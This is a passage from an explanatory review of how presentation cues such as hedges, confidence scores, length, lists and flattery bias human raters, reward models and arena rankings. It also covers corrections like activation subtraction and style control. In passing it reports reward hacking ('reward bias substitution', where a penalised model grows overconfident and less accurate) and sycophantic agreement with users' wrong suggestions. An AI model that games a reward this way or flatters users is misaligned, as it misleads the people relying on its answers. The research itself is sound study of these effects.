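In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found a similar bias with numerical confidence scores. They added a line stating a confidence score to answers from RewardBench, a collection of paired answers in which one is known to be better. High scores were chosen at random from 7 to 10, and low scores from 0 to 3.

When two identical answers had different confidence scores, the reward models consistently favoured the more confident copy. This happened whether the copied answer was the better or the worse one in its original pair. When the better answer had low confidence and the worse one had high confidence, the models chose the worse answer much more often than without the scores.

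Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets generally lack explicit confidence scores, so reward models probably did not learn their bias toward high confidence scores from raters who rewarded them. The models may have extended a preference for confident wording to numbers, or the bias may have come from the language models they were built on.

### Subtracting a bias from the model's activations

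Fein and colleagues also tried to remove biases without retraining the reward models. A reward model converts each text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and its last layer turns these into a score. The researchers averaged the activations for hedged answers, did the same for plain answers, and took the difference:

p = (average with hedge − average without hedge), rescaled to length 1

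This p is a direction in the space of activations, and it points from plain answers towards hedged ones. For any new answer with activations h, the researchers subtract the part of h that lies along p:

new h = h − (p · h)p

The product p · h measures how far the activations extend in the hedge direction. For example, with only two activations, if h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), then p · h is 3 and the new activations are (0, 4). A real model has hundreds or thousands of activations, but the calculation is the same.

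If the last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of activations, w · h, the subtraction lowers the score by (p · h)(w · p). The first factor, like c, measures how strongly the cue is present, and the second, like b, measures the cue's effect on the score. The method therefore removes something like bc from the score, as long as a single direction captures the cue and little else.

For hedges it worked well. The table averages the results over the four sets of questions.

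| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer scored above plain one: before | After | Accuracy lost by hedging the right answer: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 34% | 46% | 9.4 points | −3.6 |
| Skywork (Qwen, 0.6B) | 5% | 60% | 30.6 points | −1.5 |
| Skywork (Qwen, 8B) | 13% | 64% | 23.1 points | 1.8 |
| AllenAI (Llama, 8B) | 26% | 70% | 22.6 points | 0.5 |
| Skywork (Llama, 8B) | 5% | 60% | 27.1 points | 0.8 |

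(The sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. DeBERTa's small penalty is no sign of good judgment, since it did little better than guess on these questions even without hedges.)

After the subtraction, how the models scored hedges also depended on whether they could answer the question. A model usually scored the plain version higher if it had ranked the right answer first, but scored the hedged version higher on average if it had not. The activations evidently contained some information about the model's own reliability, which the general penalty for hedges had obscured.

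The same method also reduced length bias and position bias, the tendency to score an answer differently depending on where it appears in a list of options, in at least some models. For stated confidence, the best amount to subtract varied by model. Full subtraction doubled the link between confidence and correctness in the larger Qwen-based model but weakened it in both Llama-based models, where confidence had already been a fairly good guide to correctness.

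Agreement with the user resisted the method. Even when a model could identify the right answer, it favoured a wrong answer that the user had suggested between 24% and 63% of the time. Subtracting an "agreement" direction also removed helpful agreement. On one set of questions, it cut the AllenAI model's agreement with correct suggestions from 78% to 20%, but its agreement with wrong ones only from 55% to 52%. (This is sycophancy and not a presentation effect, but it shows where the method fails.)

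Fein and colleagues also found that rewards depended slightly on how closely an answer resembled the typical output of a particular language model. The correlations averaged about 0.1 and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. They doubt that subtracting one direction could remove this bias, because style is too entangled with content.

If a reward model can detect a chatbot's writing style, it can also absorb rater biases caused by cues outside the text, such as the chatbot's voice or speed. Raters who like the voice of a company's chatbot would lead the reward model to give higher scores to anything written in that chatbot's style.

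Subtracting several biases at once slightly lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The AllenAI model's accuracy fell more, by about two points.

### Length, and what happens when developers correct for it

Length is a useful case for studying what corrections do, because developers have tried for years to correct the preference for long answers. Fein and colleagues had a small Llama model answer school mathematics problems with a correct solution, an incorrect one of similar length, and a padded version of the correct one. The padded solutions averaged 477 words, compared with 171 for the originals. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

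| Reward model | Original correct solution | Padded correct solution | Padded, after removing the length direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork (Qwen, 0.6B) | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork (Qwen, 8B) | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI (Llama, 8B) | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork (Llama, 8B) | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa could not tell right solutions from wrong ones of the same length, but it chose the right solution 84% of the time when that solution was longer, because it was rewarding length. The four newer models favored brevity and often chose a short wrong solution over a long right one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to discourage wordiness.

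The small model that padded the solutions may have introduced mistakes or confusing steps, which could explain some of the drop. But subtracting the length direction reversed most of the drop in three of the four newer models, which suggests that length itself was largely responsible.

All five newer models still gave higher scores to longer answers on the more varied answers in RewardBench 2, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.61. Some of those longer answers were presumably better. A reward model can therefore penalise padding in a mathematical solution and still generally score longer answers higher, and a single figure for "length bias" would not capture both effects.

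Lamparth and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Fein's, found a related problem in a length correction published by Huang and colleagues. The correction adjusts scores until they no longer rise with length across a whole collection of answers. On a set of general requests, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But during training, a reward model compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, all four newer models gave longer answers lower scores after the correction, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before.

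The two results are compatible because prompts differ. If some prompts get answers that are both longer and better, length and score will rise together across the collection even when the reward model has no length bias within each prompt. Removing the overall correlation then penalizes longer answers unnecessarily.

### Do reward models share people's preferences?

To say that a reward model inherited a bias from raters, we need to know whether people have the same bias. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared people's biases with those of reward models. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to make them longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer. It also rewrote each original, so that both versions would carry any general effects of rewriting. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and four reward models scored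 the same pairs.

The reward models disagreed with the majority of the three people on 39.4% of pairs, while a model that chose at random would disagree on about half. Some disagreement is unavoidable, because two panels of three people would not always agree.

Disagreement between the models and people varied widely by feature. It was low for lists, which the models chose over prose in 89.5% of cases, because people liked lists about as much. It was highest for jargon and vagueness, where the models' choices went against the human majority more than half the time. Across all five features, the presence of a feature had a correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's, so overall people mildly disliked the features that the model rewarded.

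Some of these features change an answer's content as well as its presentation. A vague answer makes different claims from a specific one. In the researchers' example, the longer answer about exercise adds a recommendation of 30 minutes a day. Lists and jargon come closer to changing only the presentation.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer had a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. They suggest that the reward models turned these modest imbalances into much stronger preferences.

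The researchers then trained the models on extra pairs in which the losing answer had been given an unwanted feature. The models' overall disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mainly because of improvements on vagueness and jargon. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% over lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% over flattery. The original models had favored lists about as much as people did, and flattery less, so training them against these features moved them further from human preferences.

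### How much of the training data came from people

Most of the preferences in this training data did not come from humans, although Bharadwaj and colleagues describe them as human. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists the source of every label in the collection.

| How the preferred answer was chosen | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, another reward model | 59,539 | 72.6% |
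| GPT-4 | 8,504 | 10.4% |
| People's ratings of helpfulness | 7,221 | 8.8% |
| A rule applied to safety labels | 6,709 | 8.2% |

(Bharadwaj and colleagues used version 0.2 of the collection, in which the shares may differ slightly.)

Only about one pair in eleven reflects people's opinions of how good two answers were. The list also counts the safety pairs as human, which would bring the human share to 17%, but the developers chose the winners of those pairs by a rule that favours refusing harmful requests and complying with harmless ones. The imbalance in favour of lists is therefore mostly evidence of ArmoRM's and GPT-4's preferences.

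ArmoRM is also one of the models in which Leng and colleagues found a bias towards high confidence scores. It was trained on a mixture of about 700,000 pairs, more than half of them labelled by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A bias can thus pass from a language model to a reward model, and then into the next reward model's training data, without any person expressing it.

The newer Skywork models in Fein and colleagues' study depend even less on direct human choices. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained them on 26 million pairs. People checked labels only in the first stage, which had roughly a million pairs, and language models labelled many of those. Even if people had labelled all of them, they would have labelled only about 4% of the total.

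The annotators' indirect influence was larger. The developers showed human-checked examples to the language models that labelled other pairs, and used a reward model trained only on human-checked data to filter the rest. But the annotators followed written guidelines for each pair and had to check facts with a search engine, which should make them less dependent on cues such as a confident tone than raters who simply report which answer they like.

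The checking seems to have helped. In one test, labels from people who followed the full procedure raised a reward model's average benchmark score by 3.2 points, compared with 0.4 points for labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers.

The hedge penalty in these models is therefore not a reliable measurement of human bias. Human raters may well dislike hedges, as Zhou and colleagues' preference datasets suggest, but labels from language models could produce the same penalty. In the experiment with Queneau's stories, AI raters showed a stronger bias towards the "human" label than people did. The reward model that Zhou and colleagues studied comes from the same project as DeBERTa, and only one of its four training datasets was synthetic. DeBERTa had the smallest hedge penalty of the five models, but it was also the least accurate, so the comparison is weak evidence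 about where the penalty comes from.

### From a biased reward model to a trained system

Unlike Fein and colleagues, Leng and colleagues examined whether reward models' biases affect the language models that developers train with them. They first compared existing models before and after RLHF or a similar method, and found that the trained versions stated high confidence much more often. These versions had also gone through other changes, so the comparison is only suggestive.

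In a more controlled experiment, they then gave a reward model extra training so that it would score a good answer higher when it expressed high confidence and a bad answer higher when it expressed low confidence. They trained one language model against this corrected reward model and another against the original, using the same prompts. The first model stated its confidence more accurately. Only the reward model differed, so the original's bias must have contributed to the overconfidence.

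On mathematics questions, the corrected method's average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 6.44 points smaller than ordinary RLHF's, and its accuracy was 2.73 points higher.

Correcting for length bias can also create a new problem. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with the largest Llama-based Skywork reward model, subtracting points for each word or part of a word in an answer. They ran the training four times at each of three penalty settings, including no penalty. The table compares the runs with no penalty to those with the largest.

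| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Answers became shorter, as the researchers intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only those would have missed both problems.

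Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. When a penalty blocks one way to earn a high score, training pushes the model towards others. A length penalty discourages hedges because they add words, and the reward model already gives confident answers higher scores. However, the rise in confidence was small compared with the loss of accuracy, and the model may also have left out reasoning that helped it find the answer.

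They also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can show whether a correction has removed a bias or moved it elsewhere, because the model writes different answers after training and the bias may appear only in those. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to rule this out.

In the runs without a length penalty, the language model's stated confidence did not change, even though the reward model had one of the strongest hedge penalties in Fein and colleagues' tests. The language model was already a highly confident assistant, so its confidence may have had little room to rise. Stating a number when asked is also different from hedging in ordinary prose. Either way, a bias in a reward model's scores does not guarantee a visible change in the language model trained with it.

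Nobody seems to have traced a presentation effect from people's ratings through a reward model to a trained system. Cho and colleagues came closest by training language models on listeners' choices. But they also used instructions and examples, and had no matching group of readers, so we can't tell how much the listeners' preferences changed the models' answers.

A full test could use hedges, because researchers can add them without changing what an answer asserts. They would insert hedges at random into pairs of answers with known accuracy, so that hedged answers were no worse than plain ones. People's votes on these pairs would give a direct estimate of b. The researchers would then train two reward models from the same language model, one on these votes and the other on different people's votes on the same answers without hedges.

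If both reward models penalised hedges equally, the raters' dislike of hedges would not be the cause, and the likely source would be the underlying language model. If only the model trained on hedged answers penalised hedges, the penalty would have come from the raters, and the researchers could check whether it was larger or smaller than b. Finally, they would train a chatbot with each reward model and count how often each chatbot hedged when it was right and when it was wrong.

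## Collecting preferences so that presentation can be measured or removed

Corrections inside a reward model come after raters' reactions to content and presentation have merged into a single choice. Arenas and annotation teams can address many presentation cues earlier, while they collect the choices. They can hide some cues or make them identical for both answers. They can vary others at random and record the variation, so that anyone with the data can measure the effect.

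### Hiding who wrote each answer

Arenas hide the models' names until after the vote, which prevents the kind of bias that source labels caused in the experiment with Queneau's stories. But names can leak, for example when a visitor asks a model what it is called. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a filter that uses a language model to find such conversations. The filter flags fewer than 4% of votes, and the site discards them.

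A model's style can also reveal its identity. In 2024 OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini had a distinctive style full of lists and line breaks, according to Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*. A regular visitor could learn to recognise it, and filtering prompts would not prevent that. An arena could measure this by asking some voters to guess each model's developer before it reveals the names. If the guesses are no better than chance, recognition probably has little influence on the votes.

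Earlier messages in a conversation can also affect votes. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its one-to-one chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Arena found that a model had an advantage in these votes if it came from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier messages. Visitors may have favoured a familiar style, or the related model may have continued the conversation better, and hiding the models' names doesn't show which explanation is right.

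### Showing every answer in the same way

If both answers have the same voice, layout and speed, none of these can favour one over the other, though matching them is difficult in practice. The compar:IA developers wanted replayed answers to look like streamed ones, but a server flaw prevented this for months. The recorded durations revealed the problem, so an arena should log how each answer actually appeared rather than assume the software worked as intended.

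Answers streamed side by side can still differ in timing. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes an arena inside a chat application, where users occasionally compare their current model with a randomly chosen one. The application hides both models' names and streams both answers, each at its own model's pace. After adjustment for length and formatting, answers that took longer to load tended to win more often.

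Scale AI suggests that users may take a longer wait as a sign of deeper thinking, but notes that something unmeasured could explain the result. Answer quality is a plausible explanation, because versions of Claude that used extended thinking beat the ordinary versions on harder prompts, where the slower answers may have been better. The congestion study on compar:IA adjusted for the amount of reasoning and found no sign that slowness itself won votes.

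An arena could remove differences in response speed by holding back both answers until the slower one is complete, then revealing them at the same readable speed. That would suit a ranking of texts, but a ranking of services should keep the real delays because customers will experience them.

Whether to make formatting uniform is a similar choice. Scale AI displayed answers as each model formatted them, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often left out Markdown, the simple code that chat software turns into headings, bold type and lists. Both models tended to rank lower. Stripping the formatting from every answer would remove their disadvantage, but it would also remove tables and numbered steps that make some answers easier to use.

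### Rating in the medium people will use

Raters can compare two answers differently when they hear them than when they read them, so a company that trains a voice assistant should collect at least some of its preference data from people who listen to the answers.

Researchers who collect preferences between spoken answers should check that raters listened carefully. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, the software logged replays, decision times and changes of mind. Researchers can use these logs to identify raters who barely compared the answers.

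Matching the medium does not fully reproduce real use, because most annotators judge answers to somebody else's question. In the same study, however, outside readers' scores averaged within half a point of those from the PRISM participants who had held the conversations. The difference was not significant, but similar averages do not prove that the two groups preferred the same answers.

Listening also takes longer and introduces new cues, such as the voice. A company whose product works in both text and speech would need two sets of ratings, and should check whether the two sets agree before combining them.

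### Randomising a cue and recording it

Randomising a cue lets researchers measure its influence on votes, but does not remove that influence from individual votes. The replays on compar:IA are the best example, because the site randomly chose which eligible answers to replay and every replay was marked in the public data.

However, there was no record of which fresh answers could have been replays or how likely a replay was, so Chen and colleagues had to infer both from the conversation logs.

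Their results also show why an arena should keep ties in its data. A replay made voters 9.8 percentage points less likely to declare a tie, from a base of 36.1%. The replay penalty was 15.9 points on a score that counts a tie as half a win. A dataset without ties would have shown only the 25.8-point penalty among decisive votes.

Researchers can also randomise a cue to test a training method. In *BA-DPO* (2026), a language model signs its answers with names from different groups equally often, and the researchers generate preference labels with biases of known size. If the trained model then favours one group of names, the imbalance must have come from the preference stage. This design can test whether a correction works, but not whether real raters have the bias.

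Randomisation measures only the cues that someone thought to vary, and it gives some raters a worse experience. Length is especially difficult to vary on its own, because a longer version of an answer usually adds content.

### Adjusting votes for style

When nobody randomised a cue, researchers can try to adjust for it statistically. The best-known method is style control, which LMSYS, the research group that started Chatbot Arena, introduced in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains that it adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

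log-odds that A beats B = (sA − sB) + g1z1 + g2z2 + g3z3 + g4z4

Here sA and sB are the models' scores. Each z measures how the answers differ in one feature: length, headings, bold type or lists. Each g is the weight that voters seem to give that feature. The software estimates the scores and the weights together from the votes. For each feature, it calculates a relative difference:

z = (amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

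For answers of 520 and 500 tokens (words or parts of words), the difference in length divided by the total length is 20/1,020, or about 0.02. For answers of 40 and 20 tokens, it is 20/60, or about 0.33. The 20-token difference counts for much more in the second pair because one answer is twice as long as the other. The software then rescales the differences so that the weights are comparable.

Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. If the rescaling uses standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other would win about 56% of decisive votes between equally strong models. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so that weight included some of the effect of length.

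The table shows how the adjustment changed some models' overall ranks. Models could share a rank.

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

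The two small models fell furthest, while Claude 3 Opus rose by six places. (LMSYS writes that Llama 3.1 405B also rose substantially, but its overall rank stayed the same. It rose by one place on difficult prompts.)

Arena has since tested a version of the method that also counts emojis and uses a language model to classify each answer's tone. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked lower with this version, and Claude 3.7 ranked higher. Arena has also published Arena-Rank, the software that calculates its leaderboards, so anyone can run the adjustment on the votes Arena releases.

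The same correction does not suit every kind of question. In August 2025, Arena made the plain Bradley–Terry model the default for its search leaderboard because style affected search votes differently from ordinary chat votes. In May 2026, it added two terms for comparisons that begin inside one-to-one chats. One adjusts for an advantage for the answer on the left, and the other for the advantage of models from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier messages.

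### Can the adjustment remove real quality?

The main objection to style control is that what makes an answer good may also make it longer or better organised. LMSYS acknowledges this and gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer longer and more accurate.

Suppose a certain amount of extra text raises an answer's log-odds of being preferred by 0.10 because it makes the answer look thorough, and by another 0.15 because it adds useful content. The regression would combine these into a length effect of 0.25. A model that usually writes that much more than its rivals would lose 0.25 from its score, including the 0.15 (26 points on an arena scale) that came from useful content.

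Tone raises the same difficulty. Arena found that answers with a very negative tone beat those with a neutral tone 54% of the time, probably because some visitors had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. For such requests, a harsh tone is part of a good answer. Loading time may be another case. When Scale AI adjusted for loading time alone, Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking fell from second place to seventh. If the extra time improved the answers, the adjustment penalised the model for useful work.

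Defenders can reply that an adjusted ranking estimates something different from the ordinary one, namely which model would win if both answers were equally long and formatted alike. An arena can publish both. The adjusted ranking is also harder to manipulate, since a developer gains less by making a model wordier.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence for the reply. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, a language model compares each answer with one from a baseline model. Estimating what this judge would prefer if the two answers were equally long raised the benchmark's correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking, which is based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. The adjustment therefore removed a preference for length that the AI judge had and human voters did not fully share. The result is not evidence that the voters were wrong to like longer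 answers, because their votes were the standard of comparison.

The dispute depends on whether the estimated weights measure the effect of style alone. An arena could test this for formatting by showing the same answer with its Markdown rendered to some visitors and as plain text to others, and then use the measured effect in the regression. LMSYS said in 2024 that it looked forward to running randomised trials of length and formatting, but Arena's changelog, which begins in July 2025, lists none.

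### Why more raters do not remove a shared bias

Collecting more ratings reduces random noise, and the Spearman–Brown formula predicts by how much. This formula underlies the averaged ICCs in the study of readers and listeners, where the reliability of readers' scores rose from 0.241 for one person to 0.74 for an average of 8.9 people. With 100 readers, it would be 0.97.

These figures measure consistency, not correctness. If two groups of raters respond to the same cue, their averages will agree on the same mistake.

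We can see this by splitting a rating into three parts:

rating = quality + shared response to the cue + individual noise

Averaging reduces random differences between raters but not a bias they share. If everyone gives a confident answer six extra points, the average will be six points too high whether there are nine raters or 900.

Suppose a third of the variation that raters share comes from a cue unrelated to quality. The correlation between their average rating and true quality is then the square root of two-thirds of that average's reliability. This gives 0.70 for nine raters and 0.80 for 100, and adding more raters cannot raise it above 0.82. A shared bias can also make the data look more reliable, because it increases agreement among raters.

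### Why raters' reasons are not enough

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen and colleagues used PRISM to test how much can be learned by simply asking raters what influences them. Before their conversations, participants said how important they found qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety. The researchers compared these priorities with the ratings that 1,396 people gave to 29,347 answers.

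The researchers measured twelve features of each answer. Seven were rough measures of qualities the survey had asked about, such as relevance to the prompt as a measure of helpfulness. The other five, which the survey had not asked about, included length, use of lists and headings, and refusal language. Among answers to the same prompt, these five explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the seven. An increase of one standard deviation in the use of lists and headings was associated with a rating 1.93 points higher, and the same increase in refusal language with a rating 2.14 points lower.

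On average, people who said they valued a quality more did not give noticeably more weight to the text feature meant to represent it (a difference of 0.09 points, 95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.25). This does not mean they misreported their priorities, because they gave relatively high ratings to models that other participants considered strong on the qualities they said they valued, and several of the text features were poor measures of what people perceive.

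Participants also rated how much each quality had mattered to a particular choice. These ratings were strongly associated with their impressions of the same quality in the answer (0.55 standard deviations), but only weakly with the answer's length (0.045). Someone may sincerely choose an answer because it seems informative without realising that its length helped create that impression. Chen and colleagues conclude that anyone auditing preference data has to measure features such as length directly, alongside the reasons raters give.

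Concrete comments were more revealing. People who more often asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. A simple text search found such requests from only 7% of participants, though it missed many indirect ones. Asking everyone directly about length would probably reveal more than asking whether they value helpfulness.

The reasons raters can choose from can also hide the effect of a cue. On compar:IA, voters criticised the content of replayed texts even when only the display had changed. None of the labels they could pick covered speed or the way the text appeared, so even voters who knew that the display had put them off could not have chosen a label for it.

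Requiring raters to explain their choices more fully may not help either. For most of their human comparisons, Bharadwaj and colleagues required detailed justifications and told raters to pay close attention to content and formatting. They did not test whether these instructions changed the raters' choices. Telling raters to attend to formatting could even increase its influence.

### Fact-checking, training and warnings

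If raters check facts separately from giving their overall preference, researchers can see when they preferred a false answer. But Hosking and colleagues found that people who mark errors as a separate task can still miss most of them in confident answers. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors did better than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Scoring accuracy separately improved the language models' judgments but did not significantly improve the crowd workers'.

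Giving raters evidence seems to help more than asking them a separate question. In the experiment with the fictional assistant Theta, links to sources helped people reject wrong answers. The Skywork team got more useful labels from a procedure that included checking facts with a search engine. Neither study measured whether evidence weakened the effect of a particular cue, and the Skywork procedure changed several things at once.

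One way to keep presentation cues out of fact-checking would be to give checkers a plain list of the claims in an answer, without its tone, layout or voice. They would check each claim against a source and record what they found. Other raters would see the full answer and give their preferences. The list would have to keep hedges that change a claim's meaning, since "may cause" and "causes" can require different verdicts.

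There is less evidence about training raters. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, gave 33 computer science students an hour of interactive training before they judged 720 pairs of answers. Two students judged each pair, once by scoring the answers separately and once by choosing between them. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.48 for the scores and 0.43 for the choices on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

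The format also changed individual verdicts. When the researchers converted each student's scores into a choice, the result exactly matched that student's direct choice in only 60% of cases. But this experiment can't show whether training works, because it had no untrained group and the instructions deliberately left "quality" open to interpretation. Better agreement would not have shown less bias either, since training can teach everyone the same mistake.

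No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned raters of AI answers to receive training, a warning or neither, and then measured whether a presentation effect shrank. Researchers could add a hedge at random to one of two matched answers and warn half the raters that tone is a poor guide to accuracy. They would need to include both correct and incorrect answers, because a warning that made raters distrust all confident answers would lead them to accept fewer errors but also to reject correct answers.

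### How many votes an experiment needs

The simplest experiment uses pairs of equally good answers. For each vote, the software randomly gives one answer the cue. Without a presentation effect, the answer with the cue should win half the decisive votes. The number of independent votes needed to detect a shift of size d is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the shift. The 0.25 is the variance of a vote when both sides are equally likely to win.

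| Share won by the answer with the cue | Shift | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 5 points | 784 |
| 60% | 10 points | 196 |
| 76% | 26 points | about 30 |

A purpose-built test would therefore quickly detect an effect the size of the replay penalty. Thirty votes would not measure it precisely, since the margin of error would still be about 15 percentage points either way. The smaller effect, a 55% win rate, is also worth detecting because it corresponds to about 35 points on an arena scale, close to the 38 points that separated first place from third on Scale AI's leaderboard in September 2025.

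Real experiments need more votes than the table lists. If 36% of votes are ties, getting 784 decisive votes takes about 1,230 votes in total. Votes from the same person may also be correlated. If each rater votes ten times and the correlation between those votes is 0.05, the required number rises by 45%.

Testing a remedy is even harder than detecting a bias. Suppose responses with a certain cue normally win 60% of votes, and a warning reduces this to 55%. Detecting that difference would take about 1,530 decisive votes in each group, almost 16 times as many in total as detecting the original effect. This may be one reason researchers have documented many biases but tested few ways to reduce them.

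### What a dataset should record

Other researchers can check for presentation effects only if they know what each rater saw and how the software chose it. A useful dataset would include the following information.

| Record | What it allows others to check |
|---|---|
| Full text, and whether the software displayed its formatting | Effects of length, lists and wording |
| Medium, voice, position and order | Differences between reading and listening, and advantages for one side |
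| When each part of the answer reached the rater | Effects of delay and streaming |
| Which answers could have received a cue, with what probability, and which did | The effect of the cue itself |
| Ties, skipped votes and abandoned comparisons | Whether a cue changed who voted |
| An anonymous code for each rater | Whether a few people account for a result |
| Instructions, training and pay | Whether the task encouraged careful checking |
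| Who or what chose the winner | Whether a bias came from people or from another model |
| A separate fact check, with its sources | Whether raters preferred false answers |

Some of these records conflict with privacy. compar:IA requires no account, and Termignon and colleagues say that it collects no demographic information, so nobody can check whether a cue affects some groups more than others. The site also removes the roughly 5% of conversations that seem to contain personal data. *BA-DPO* reports no known public dataset that both identifies its annotators by code or name and contains answers with markers of gender or race, such as a signature.

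Sites also differ in how much data they release. compar:IA publishes its source code and most of its conversations and votes, which allowed outsiders to work out what the cache had done. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* says the site publishes its ranking software but only a fraction of its data. Scale AI does not give outsiders the preference data behind its rankings, so they cannot test whether its users rewarded slowness itself or whether the slow answers were better.
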